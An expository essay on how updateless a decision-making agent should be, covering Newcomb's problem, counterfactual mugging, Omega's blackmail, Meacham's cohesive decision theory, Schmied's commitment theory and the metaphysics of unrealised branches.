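# How updateless to be: a question of decision theory, or of what exists and matters?

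## Updating, updatelessness and the choice of degree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure about the world and the effects of its choice. The agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be, and a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Most decision theorists agree that it should maximise expected utility, the average of those scores weighted by probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. On the usual view, the agent uses its probabilities after updating on its evidence. On the updateless view, it follows the plan that looks best according to its prior, even when its evidence shows that doing so will leave it worse off. Partly updateless agents set aside some kinds of evidence when they choose and use the rest. People also disagree about how much evidence an agent should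 set aside, and about what sort of question that is.

### Acts and policies

Updating means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. The agent assigns zero probability to every possibility that conflicts with the observation and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one. Someone who gave heads a probability of one half and then sees the coin land tails gives heads a probability of zero.

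After updating, the agent compares the acts open to it. Write o for the observation, a for an act and U for utility. The best act is the one that maximises

E[U | a, o],

the expected utility given that the agent does a and has seen o. This is the formula of evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act on whose performance expected utility is highest. Causal decision theory (CDT) differs in one respect. It treats the act as an intervention from outside, so that an act earns credit only for what it causes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum up the contrast in two slogans: the evidential agent wants the act with the best news value, the causal agent the act with the best effects.

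Newcomb's problem is the standard case that separates EDT from CDT. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor, right in 99% of past cases, expected the agent to take only the closed box, and otherwise it holds nothing. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what the closed box holds. It expects $990,000 from taking only that box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the closed box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what the closed box holds, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so it takes both.

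CDT and EDT agents disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both update. An updateless agent ranks policies instead, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Writing π for a policy, it looks for the one that maximises

E[U | π],

with no observation behind the bar, and then does whatever that policy assigns to what it in fact sees.

The second formula makes two changes to the first, and an updateless agent needs both. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that ranks policies but still conditions on what it has seen will almost always behave like one that ranks acts. An agent that stops conditioning on what it has seen but still ranks single acts has a different problem. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a game. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice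 of $10 or $20. The experimenter also works out what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that picks a whole policy will choose $20 whichever way the coin lands, but one that optimises each answer separately can settle on $10 if its prior leads it to expect that its other answer would be $10.

Whether to update is a separate question from whether to follow CDT or EDT, as a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 in the first. An EDT agent that sees the million has nothing left to learn about the box's contents, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. The predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent nearly always find the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues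 put these agents' expected winnings at $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 whenever it saw the million can expect $990,010, and the updateless versions of both CDT and EDT follow that policy.

Two updateless theories recur in the literature. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out on LessWrong in 2009, chooses the policy that is best according to its prior. Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere anyone runs or predicts the function. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an updateless CDT agent defects because its choice does not physically cause the copy's choice, but an FDT agent cooperates because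 the same function determines both choices.

### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb the updateless agent usually ends up with a million dollars, which makes its policy easy to like. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised a case without such a reward. Omega, the usual name for an honest and extremely good predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. The agent's answer will affect nothing else.

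By the prior, the sum is easy. A policy of paying brings $10,000 with probability one half and costs $100 with probability one half:

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing yields nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its expected value is zero. After the agent sees tails, heads has probability zero, so paying is worth minus $100 and refusing is worth nothing. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse. An updateless agent pays, even though it knows it will not receive the $10,000.

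Nobody disputes that an agent who heard of the game early enough should bind itself to pay. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. How early the agent must sign depends on its decision theory. According to the wiki entry, an EDT agent would accept such a bond at any time before it learns how the coin fell, since it takes its own choice as evidence of what Omega predicted. A CDT agent would accept only before Omega had examined it, because a bond signed afterwards cannot affect a prediction Omega has already made. The dispute concerns an agent that had no chance to commit and learns of the game and the result together. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) likens its defence of updating to the view that an agent with the opportunity to commit should pay, while one "born into" the problem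 should not.

The usual statement of the case rules out several ordinary reasons to pay. Omega never returns, so the agent cannot be paying to build a reputation. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in, so the agent is not paying to benefit its counterparts there either. Omega may also predict by simulation, and an agent that suspects it is the simulation could pay on ordinary grounds, since its payment might then bring about the $10,000. The wiki entry assumes this suspicion away, but grants that it can lead CDT and EDT agents to the same answer as UDT.

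The same structure appears in a less exotic card game, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe in *Embedded Agency* and regard as equivalent. Alice draws a high or a low card, may show it if she likes, and does better the less others suspect that it is high. When she draws a low card, she has every reason to show it. But if she always shows low cards, others can infer that a card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she must also hide the low card and accept a worse result for the sake of a draw that did not happen. Demski and Garrabrant think UDT handles such cases elegantly, but that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. Few agents can, which is one reason to take partial updatelessness seriously.

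### The weight of the unrealised branch

An unrealised branch is a course of events that was possible under the prior but conflicts with what the agent has observed. In counterfactual mugging, it is the branch where the coin lands heads. Suppose that the agent, when it decides, gives this branch a share w of the total weight and gives the observed branch the remaining 1 − w. This weight is an illustration, not taken from any source, and it puts the refuser and the payer on one scale.

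With weight w on heads, paying is worth

w × $10,000 − (1 − w) × $100,

and refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays when 10,000w is greater than 100 − 100w, that is, when 10,100w is greater than 100, or

w > 100/10,100 ≈ 1%.

Full updating sets w to 0, which makes the expression equal minus $100. Full updatelessness sets w to the prior probability of the branch, here one half, which gives the $4,950 again. If an agent sets w to 2%, the expression is already $102 in favor of paying.

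So with Nesov's amounts, an agent can update almost completely and still hand over the money, largely because the prize is so big. If Omega asks for c and offers b, the threshold is c/(b + c). With Omega still asking for $100, a prize of $1,000 raises the threshold to about 9%, and a prize of $150 raises it to 40%. If the prize is below $100, the threshold is above one half and even a fully updateless agent keeps its money. The smaller prizes are therefore more useful for arguing about degrees of updatelessness, as opposed to all or nothing.

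This scale is a simplification. An agent that is partly updateless in the usual sense chooses which kinds of evidence to set aside, so w is one half if these include how this coin fell and zero if they don't. Intermediate values must come from something else, such as doubt about whether the heads branch is real or weaker concern for what happens there. Some compromises don't start from a weight fixed in advance. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains to all the hypotheses or, if the bargain fails, the policy it would follow by updating.

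### Worlds and observers

Calling the heads branch unrealised assumes something about the size of the universe. A small world is a universe with no other copies of the agent, so if the coin lands tails, no copy elsewhere sees heads. A large world is a universe with so many observers that, for every observation the agent could make, some copy of the agent makes it. Some copy has therefore seen a coin like this one land heads, and "unrealised" can only mean that heads did not happen here.

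Large worlds also cause problems for updating itself. Ruling out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence works well when the evidence is "the coin landed tails", but less well when it is "I am seeing tails", because every large world contains someone who sees tails and so none is ruled out. In *Dynamic rationality*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) calls the standard Bayesian rule "clearly inadequate" for self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Philosophers have proposed several rules to supplement it. These rules often count observer-moments, each of which is one observer's experience at one time.

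Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were a random member of the actual observers in some reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should reason as if one were a random member of all possible observers. Suppose that two worlds have equal prior probability. The first contains 10 observer-moments, one of which has exactly the agent's evidence. The second contains 1,000, of which 10 have it. SIA makes the second world ten times as likely as the first, because it contains ten times as many observer-moments with the agent's evidence. SSA, with all observer-moments in the reference class, makes the first world ten times as likely, because one in 10 of its observer-moments has that evidence, compared with one in 100 in the second. If the reference class includes only observer-moments with the agent's exact evidence, SSA rules out only worlds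 in which nobody has that evidence, so the two worlds remain equally likely.

DiGiovanni notes that it doesn't matter which of these rules shapes the beliefs of an agent that follows fully updateless EDT, because the agent never acts on its updated beliefs. The choice of rule can change what any other agent does.

### What the weight might be

An agent that pays Omega acts as though w were above 1%, but this doesn't settle what w measures. There are at least three candidates: a choice of policy, a degree of existence and a degree of concern.

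Suppose first that w belongs to the agent's choice of policy. The agent is certain that the coin landed tails and may be equally certain that nobody exists in the heads branch to receive $10,000. It still counts that branch because its decision rule ranks policies using the prior, so the argument over w is about whether that rule is rational. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied describes the motive as something like cooperating with one's past self, although he argued in 2026 that the question is better put as which beings and worlds exist or matter.

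If w is a degree of existence, an agent that sees tails learns which branch it is in, but not what else exists. If it thinks the heads branch is real, it has the same sort of reason to count that branch as to count a stranger in another town. Treating w as a degree of existence can also support the refuser. One reason DiGiovanni gives for updating is that the world where the coin fell the other way "simply doesn't exist", which amounts to setting w at zero based on what exists.

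Or w may measure how much the agent cares about what happens in the heads branch, which some writers call a "caring measure". Two agents with different weights then have different values, and neither has to be mistaken about the world or about rational choice.

For any given w, the agent makes the same decision about whether to pay under all three readings. The readings differ on what could change the agent's mind. Proof that the heads branch does not exist would reduce w to zero if w is a degree of existence, but would not change w if w comes from a policy chosen using the prior. If w is a degree of concern, the effect would depend on whether the agent cares only about what exists.

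## The case for a decision-theoretic question

If the weight an agent gives an unrealised branch comes from its choice of policy, the agent can work out how updateless to be by asking which way of choosing serves it best, without settling what exists. The main support for this view comes from cases where an agent loses money by updating and almost everyone agrees on what it should have arranged beforehand.

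### A threat that mostly payers receive

In Schmied's blackmail case, Omega knows something embarrassing about the agent and threatens to publish it unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it does so only when it predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose also that exposure would cost the agent $1,000 and that Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time.

An agent whose policy is to pay receives the threat 99% of the time, so its expected loss is

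0.99 × $100 = $99.

An agent whose policy is to refuse receives the threat only when Omega makes a mistake, so its expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000 = $10.

Refusing is $89 better by the prior, but once the threat has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. CDT and EDT agents both pay then, which is why Omega threatens them. An updateless agent refuses and accepts the exposure on the rare occasion when Omega has misjudged it.

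The updateless agent has no general rule against giving in to threats. If Omega is right with probability p, payers lose 100p dollars on average and refusers lose 1,000(1 − p) dollars. Refusing is better only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, payers lose $90 on average and refusers lose $100, so a fully updateless agent pays.

### How updating undoes a plan

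An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to act, it still prefers to follow its best earlier plan. The blackmailed CDT or EDT agent is dynamically inconsistent because it would have planned to refuse but then pays.

Updating usually causes no such trouble. Write P(o) for the prior probability of an observation o, and π(o) for the act that policy π assigns to it. If the agent's response to o makes a difference only in the branch where it observes o, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation:

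E[U | π] = Σ P(o) × E[U | o, π(o)].

Each act appears in only one term of the sum, so an agent that waits, observes and picks the best act for what it has seen follows the best policy. The blackmail case breaks the assumption behind the sum, because the agent's response to the threat also affects how likely the threat is. A policy of refusing raises the loss in the threatened branch from $100 to $1,000 but cuts the probability of that branch from 99% to 1%, and an agent that updates considers only the higher loss.

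This diagnosis involves probabilities, policies and a predictor, but no claim about whether unrealised branches exist. In some cases the loss even occurs entirely in the actual world. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses one from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. An EDT agent that hears it will win backs the Red Sox, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If it hears that it will lose, it also backs the Red Sox, because it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Over ten games it can expect to lose $7, whereas an agent that always backs the Yankees can expect to win $7.

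One can see what went wrong there without holding any view about other worlds. But a CDT agent also backs the Yankees every time, even though it updates, because the announcement gives it no information about what its bet will cause. The case therefore counts against combining updating with EDT, not against updating in general.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Defenders of updating reply to all such cases that the agent should have committed itself in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave this reply in 2004, using a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one by one, faster and faster. Each piece is worth something to her, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, she does better by taking one more piece, so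 she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after some finite number, she would. The three philosophers conclude that the ability to bind oneself is very useful, and that lacking it is bad luck, not a defect of rationality. Similarly, an updater can say that a blackmailed agent with no earlier commitment is unlucky and should pay.

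Meacham rejects this defence because an agent that can bind itself has an extra option, and so faces a different decision problem. Good results in that problem don't excuse bad results in the original one. He grants that a decision rule is not at fault if no rule could have avoided the bad result without binding. But some rules do avoid it, and he constructs one, called cohesive decision theory.

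The rule ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its utilities and the acts open to it. Write ic for the agent's initial credences, iu for its initial utilities and CS for the proposition that it follows a given strategy. The cohesive expected utility of the strategy is

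CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

summed over possible worlds w. The colon leaves room for either side of the older dispute: an evidential version reads ic(w : CS) as the credence in w conditional on CS, and a causal version reads it as the credence in w on the causal supposition that CS holds. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs whatever act it assigns to the present problem. Facing blackmail, it refuses.

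Eve's story supports ranking strategies instead of individual acts, but it doesn't support ranking them with initial credences. She learns nothing along the way that changes her mind, so her trouble comes from judging acts one at a time, and she could avoid it by ranking strategies with her current credences. Support for using initial credences has to come from other cases, such as the blackmail or the baseball bets.

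Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent does what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever thought about the matter. In some older proposals by David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman, by contrast, an agent has reason to carry through plans it has actually made. Meacham's agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which makes his theory the clearest statement of updatelessness as a rule of rational choice. Meacham acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks. He imagines an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but who expects to give in and drink. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go.

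### Commitment theory

Schmied offers a version for people who can't accept that refusing the blackmailer is rational. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit in advance to refusing. It therefore seems good to make one general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment" and thinks the case for making it is close to a tautology. He calls the study of what it covers "commitment theory". Decision theory then studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how an agent can make its future self choose irrationally when that is beneficial. People who make the great commitment will act as FDT agents do, without having to claim that they can change the past or that other realities exist.

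He tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left box is empty if Omega predicted that the agent would take it on seeing a real bomb inside, and otherwise it holds a real bomb. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent sees a real bomb in the left box. In advance, a policy of taking the left box carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box made hours of cleaning nearly certain. Someone who would have accepted that tiny risk to avoid the cleaning is now committed to taking the left box and dying.

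In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz complains that under FDT, what the agent can see in the box is irrelevant, and all that matters is what the box would hold under different assumptions about FDT's recommendation. A commitment theorist can accept this complaint. On Schmied's account, the agent knows that taking the left box is a terrible choice by ordinary standards, but does so out of something like loyalty to its past self. Schmied says that whether people could really do this is an empirical question.

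Wei Dai objected in a comment on Schmied's post that this concedes too much. He argued that rationality is supposed to tell agents what they should do, and that it makes little sense to grant that they should force themselves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account on which they should always be rational. Schmied replied that rationality may have two facets, since people already treat the choice between CDT and EDT as separate from the choice of whether to update. Their disagreement is partly about words, but Dai's version applies to every agent, while Schmied's applies primarily to agents that have made the commitment.

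### The date of an imagined commitment

An imagined commitment, unlike a signed contract, has no date, and the agent's choice can depend on which date it picks. MacAskill tried to avoid the problem by applying CDT to an agent's actual dispositions and rules as well as to its acts. Schmied objects that this fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails and could never have landed heads, it gives the heads branch no weight in judging either a disposition or an act. In situations it did not foresee, the agent has to work out what an earlier self would have committed to, so it has to decide which earlier self to consider.

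A commenter on Schmied's post suggested that any time before the agent first learns that it faces the problem is early enough. That is true for an EDT agent, but a CDT agent needs a time before Omega's prediction, as with the bond in counterfactual mugging. Schmied thinks that this limit hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting humans' earlier selves in enough detail.

Consulting a still earlier self brings in possibilities that have nothing to do with Omega. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives the example of Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would. Suppose the blackmailed agent consults a self that knew so little that it gave even odds to living on Earth or in Lizard World. On Earth, a policy of refusing is worth $89 more than a policy of paying. If the lizards reward payers with more than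 $89, paying is the better policy overall, and the agent should pay on Earth even though it knows it is not in Lizard World. If the earlier self gave Lizard World only one chance in a million, the reward would have to exceed about $89 million. An agent that consults a slightly later self, one that already knew it was on Earth, refuses.

Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences". They might be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since there is no evident reason to favour the first over the last. He prefers to read them as the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether these must be the same for every agent. On a third reading, they are the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. An agent unsure of its initial credences can average over the candidates, weighting each by how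 likely the agent now thinks it is to be the right one.

Even a starting point with no evidence does not guarantee the familiar answers. Meacham notes that if an EDT agent's initial credences already encode what is in both of Newcomb's boxes, it will take both even if it can bind itself, because taking one box never looked likely to make it rich. The argument from earlier commitment therefore yields a definite answer only once we specify what the earlier self was unsure about.

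### What to learn before committing

An updateless agent learns. As Meacham points out, a strategy can assign different acts to different credences, so what the agent has found out affects what it does. The worry is about the prior the agent uses to rank strategies. The less information that prior contains, the better the agent can coordinate its acts across branches, but the more it has to rely on beliefs it now knows to be poor.

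The game of chicken shows the danger. Two drivers head towards each other. Winning is worth 1, swerving 0 and crashing −10. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but a rival who knows this will simply refuse to swerve. It can therefore pay to commit first. Someone who starts out 95% sure that the other driver will swerve expects

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

from committing to drive straight on, which is better than the 0 from swerving. If both drivers start with that prior and commit before thinking any further, they crash. Each might have been saved by learning more about the other, and each had a reason to avoid learning it, because a driver who discovers that the other has committed will want to give way.

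If an agent learns everything first and only then decides which facts to set aside, everything it has learned can influence that decision. An agent that waits until the threat has arrived before asking whether to set it aside will see that doing so costs $900. It will refuse only if something other than its updated preferences has already settled how it treats the evidence that it has been threatened.

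Degrees of updatelessness also do not form a single scale on which to look for a compromise. One agent might set aside the results of coin tosses but use everything it knows about mathematics, while another does the reverse, and neither is more updateless than the other. An agent usually cannot foresee, either, which kinds of evidence will help it and which will expose it to exploitation.

### Open-minded updatelessness

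Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed one compromise, "open-minded updatelessness", in 2023. One of them wrote in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent may revise its prior if it has become aware of a possibility it had never considered, or if it has reflected on the principles for setting priors. Ordinary evidence about possibilities already in the prior is no reason to revise it. A blackmailed agent whose prior already included such threats would therefore keep refusing, while one that had never conceived of predictors could rethink its policy when it first heard of them. Schmied doubts that the proposal ultimately works.

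Demski takes up the name and asks how updatelessness can be compatible with learning. In Demski's example, Omega returns a week after a counterfactual mugging and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. It will return every week forever, and if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. If money always has the same value to the agent, an agent with reason to pay once has the same reason to pay every week. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

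One remedy is to update the prior slowly. Under Demski's Eventual Learning condition, the agent at time t chooses the policy that is best by its original prior updated on only the first f(t) observations, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. If f(t) equals t, the agent updates fully. If f(t) is half of t, then in week 100 the agent chooses by the beliefs it held in week 50, so it still pays when Omega asks about a coin tossed in week 60, but no longer pays for one tossed in week 1. The branch weight for each coin starts at one half and later drops to zero.

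Demski does not insist on this condition. A Bayesian critic in his essay objects that an agent that eventually updates on everything is dynamically inconsistent, and so has a reason to rewrite itself as one that doesn't. Demski answers that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep its own decision rule, and that one with a broad and ignorant prior would probably rewrite itself too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since made some progress on the first point. It sketches basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their own properties over time, covering several versions of UDT. Knowing when an agent would keep its rule doesn't establish that its prior was a good one to start from.

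Demski argues for the second point with a story about designers who want to give an AI the human prior but have narrowed it down only to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which is right rather than stay updateless between the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, because they are still working out which prior to endorse and should keep revising it as they do. He therefore speaks of a "correct" prior and asks for a standard for priors that goes beyond accuracy.

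The essay also contains an early form of the bargain between hypotheses in his *Geometric UDT*. A bargainer that gave up $100 once so that another could gain $10,000 need not keep doing so indefinitely, and a fair bargain might give little to worlds as demanding as the lizards'. This would explain why the hundredth payment feels different from the first. In a single mugging, though, the branch that pays gets nothing back, so it has no reason to agree unless the payment is part of a larger deal.

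### Policies without an ontology

These proposals treat the many questions they leave open as matters of priors, learning and planning. A defender of the decision-theoretic framing can say that an act is good solely because it belongs to the best policy. The updateless agent can hold exactly the same beliefs as other agents about what exists.

For comparison, good poker players sometimes randomise, since an opponent could exploit a player who always raised with a certain hand. Suppose that a player facing a stranger for only one hand rolls a die to decide between folding and raising, and the result is to fold. She folds because she is following the equilibrium strategy, and we can explain her choice without supposing she believes there is another table at which the result was to raise.

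The comparison shows that people can judge whole strategies without any special metaphysics, but not that they will accept a known loss to follow one. In equilibrium, a player randomises between two acts only if both have the same expected value against her opponent's strategy. Folding therefore costs her nothing in expectation, whereas refusing the blackmailer costs $900.

Determinism provides a closer parallel. If the laws of nature and the past guarantee that a CDT agent will take both of Newcomb's boxes, a world with the same laws and past in which it takes only one is impossible. The agent still has to evaluate taking one box before it can reject that option, and nobody concludes that CDT is a theory about impossible worlds. Similarly, a person can give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads without supposing that the universe splits when it lands. In both cases, the alternatives are part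 of a calculation.

However, the CDT agent considers acts that its evidence has not yet ruled out, and the person with the coin has not yet looked at it. The blackmailed updateless agent has already received the threat, yet it still gives weight to a course of events in which no threat arrived. Its defenders need to explain why a probability that once expressed its ignorance should still guide it now that it knows the threat has arrived.

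Meacham foresaw the question of why an agent should depart from what is reasonable, and thinks it is hard to turn into an objection. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the question assumes that the standard theory is correct. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable. The remaining question is which rule gives the right answers across cases, and an updater has no deeper justification than this for her own rule. Meacham believes that cohesive decision theory often gives better answers.

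Schmied supports FDT but thinks its defenders still need to answer someone who is already in the situation and asks what to do and why. In his view, anyone who tries to show that the choice FDT recommends really maximises the agent's utility will face metaphysical questions. An agent that came into existence a minute ago, and has met nothing except the threat, never made the great commitment and has no past self to be loyal to. It can agree that refusers lose $10 on average and payers $99, and that it would have been better to be known as a refuser, but it can also see that refusing will now cost it $900 more than paying. The averages include all the cases in which no threat came, and unless those cases exist, or matter to the agent in some other way, it can fairly ask why they should count. A defender may answer that the rule is basic and needs no further reason, but the rule was attractive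 because of its results, and this agent already knows which of those results it will get.

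## The case for a question about what exists

If the cases in which no threat came are real, an agent that refuses the blackmailer accepts a loss here so that others like it do better elsewhere. It can justify this without any unusual rule of rationality, and how updateless it should be then depends on how much exists.

### Schmied's reframing

In a comment under his post on commitment theory, Schmied said he did not see why "how updateless should we be" was a better framing than "what should we think of as existing/mattering". Another commenter had argued that an EDT agent that updates counts some considerations twice if the universe is full of its copies. Schmied answered that in a small world it counts nothing twice, and EDT with updating "intuitively does fine". So two people who follow the same decision rule can disagree about whether updating is a mistake because they disagree about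 the size of the universe. Schmied thought it more productive to argue about that, though he said he still felt confused.

The blackmail case is a problem for this argument because it needs only one agent and one Omega. An EDT agent that updates will pay, and its expected payoff under the prior is $89 lower than a refuser's, even though it hasn't double-counted anything. Schmied could accept that an agent in a small world should pay once the threat has arrived, but he wants refusing to make sense there too, so he has to find something in the world that gives the agent a reason to refuse.

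He describes his plan in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to a sequence of three posts. He starts with commitment theory because it is the least controversial. He then argues that the full version of updateless decision theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and finally that the commitments it needs are true.

### Three claims that would justify refusing

In the second post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied considers an agent that has had no chance to commit. He sets aside the possibility that the agent is Omega's simulation. He thinks this is fair because FDT agents also respond to much weaker predictors, even ones that are right only 60% of the time. Against such a predictor, payers lose an average of $60 and refusers lose an average of 40% of the cost of exposure, so a fully updateless agent refuses if exposure would cost it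 less than $150.

Schmied sees three broad ways to make sense of refusing, and each is a claim about what reality is like.

One possibility is that alternate realities exist. The agent is in a branch where Omega threatened it, but its choice also affects other branches. Wei Dai argues in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that if all possible worlds exist, there is no reason to assign zero weight to the ones you don't observe. He recalls that his first post on UDT took a multiverse of all mathematical structures as its default setting, because we cannot rule out that they all exist or that we care about them directly. Schmied also prefers this version. Another commenter corrected Schmied's wording, pointing out that an agent can't free a no-threat branch from threats, since it already has none, but can make such branches exist more and the threatened ones less.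 Schmied agreed, then added that perhaps both descriptions work.

Another possibility is that the agent's decision affects the past. On this view there is only one reality, and by refusing, the agent makes it true that the threat never came. The refusal then makes the agent's present situation impossible, or very improbable if Omega sometimes errs. A commenter on the commitment-theory post objected to calling this a "change" to the past, arguing that a decision can settle what was always true about the past without altering it, much as a decision in a deterministic world settles the future. Schmied replied that this still implies that what the agent seems to see is almost certainly not real, which is a metaphysical claim.

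The remaining option is a form of Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers and computations exist. The agent might be the abstract computation that makes its decision, rather than the body that seems to carry it out. Schmied thinks this is the most natural way to read the causal diagrams in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which place the decision function upstream of the physical world. He quotes their account of Fiona, who faces transparent Newcomb and sees a full box. She reasons that the predictor predicts her decision procedure and that her body is "maybe" implementing it. If the procedure's output is to take both boxes, the box is probably empty and her brain is not running the procedure that responds to a full box.

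Schmied complains that the paper leaves these commitments out, and even denies in its conclusion that the theory needs any metaphysics. He finds some support in remarks by two people close to the theory. He quotes Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, as saying that the central question in FDT is whether to identify with one's algorithm. He also quotes Nate Soares, co-author of the FDT paper, from an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Soares accepts "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" as a valid counterargument to his actual position, but not the complaint that he passes up guaranteed payoffs. This is good evidence that Soares's own case rests on metaphysics, but it doesn't show that every case for refusing does.

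### Attempts to do without them

Schmied rejects the comparison with a CDT agent in a deterministic world. A CDT agent deciding whether to take one box imagines a world that would be consistent if it did, whereas a blackmailed FDT agent imagines that its choice could make its own present situation impossible. In the comments, he grants that even ordinary probability may be slightly metaphysical, but he thinks the difference in degree is enormous.

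One commenter argued that when an agent imagines different versions of the present, it is modelling Omega's reasoning in shorthand. This requires no unusual ontology, because Omega certainly exists. But the agent already knows from the threat how Omega's reasoning came out. To keep treating the prediction as open, the agent must set that knowledge aside, and Omega's existence gives it no reason to do so.

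*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes a similar argument without trying to define abstractly when two algorithms are the same. It argues that decision theory starts to become game theory whenever a predictor considers what an agent would do in situations that may never arise, and that this explains why a good policy can look irrational in some branches. Similarly, a country that has promised to retaliate may have nothing to gain from retaliating once deterrence has failed. Game theorists can explain why it helps to be a country that would retaliate, but a leader who must now give the order can still ask for a reason to give it.

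In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares offers a subtler way out by distinguishing a person from the person's decision algorithm. Someone can let the feel of the wind on their face influence a choice, or can reduce the problem to a simple abstract one and decide that. In the second case, an Omega that reasons accurately about the abstract problem is running the same algorithm, even if it never simulates the whole person. The blackmailed agent might therefore wonder whether it is the algorithm running in Omega's head.

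Schmied objects that the agent also has the full experience of being blackmailed. If it treats this experience as even slight evidence that it is a whole person, it will be more inclined to pay than an FDT agent should be. To get exactly FDT's answer, it would have to be completely agnostic about whether it was having any experience. Schmied notes that this goes further than doubting one's senses and rejects even what Descartes thought he could be sure of.

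### From freak observers to Tegmark 3.5

Schmied's own solution also begins with a doubt, the more familiar one about whether one is a freak observer. A freak observer is a chance arrangement of matter that briefly has someone's exact experience and then falls apart. The usual example is a Boltzmann brain, and Schmied adds a storm in the night sky that happens to carry out the right computation for a moment. The arrangement must have the right structure, which includes being disposed to respond in the right ways if things had gone differently, so he is not relying on the idea that one can describe any rock as performing any computation.

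Nobody can be certain that they aren't a freak observer, because a freak observer would have the same apparent memories and surroundings. Schmied concludes that everyone should give a probability above zero to being one, whatever their other views about knowledge.

He then extends the doubt to other universes. Freak observers could arise in almost any universe with enough moving parts for some to fall into the right pattern by chance. This excludes tiny universes and large but extremely simple ones. For each of the others, there is some probability that it is the real one and that the agent is a freak observer in it, in which case the world the agent thinks it sees is not real.

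A freak observer dissolves before it can act, but its universe may also contain an ordinary person who runs the same decision procedure. The freak observer's choice is then evidence of what that person would choose. An EDT agent takes this evidence into account, and an FDT agent treats the two choices as outputs of one function. A standard CDT agent does neither, so the argument gives it no reason to consider such universes.

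Agents that consider these universes always give them some weight when choosing. Schmied concludes that such agents always act as if the universes were real to some extent, and so in practice believe that they exist.

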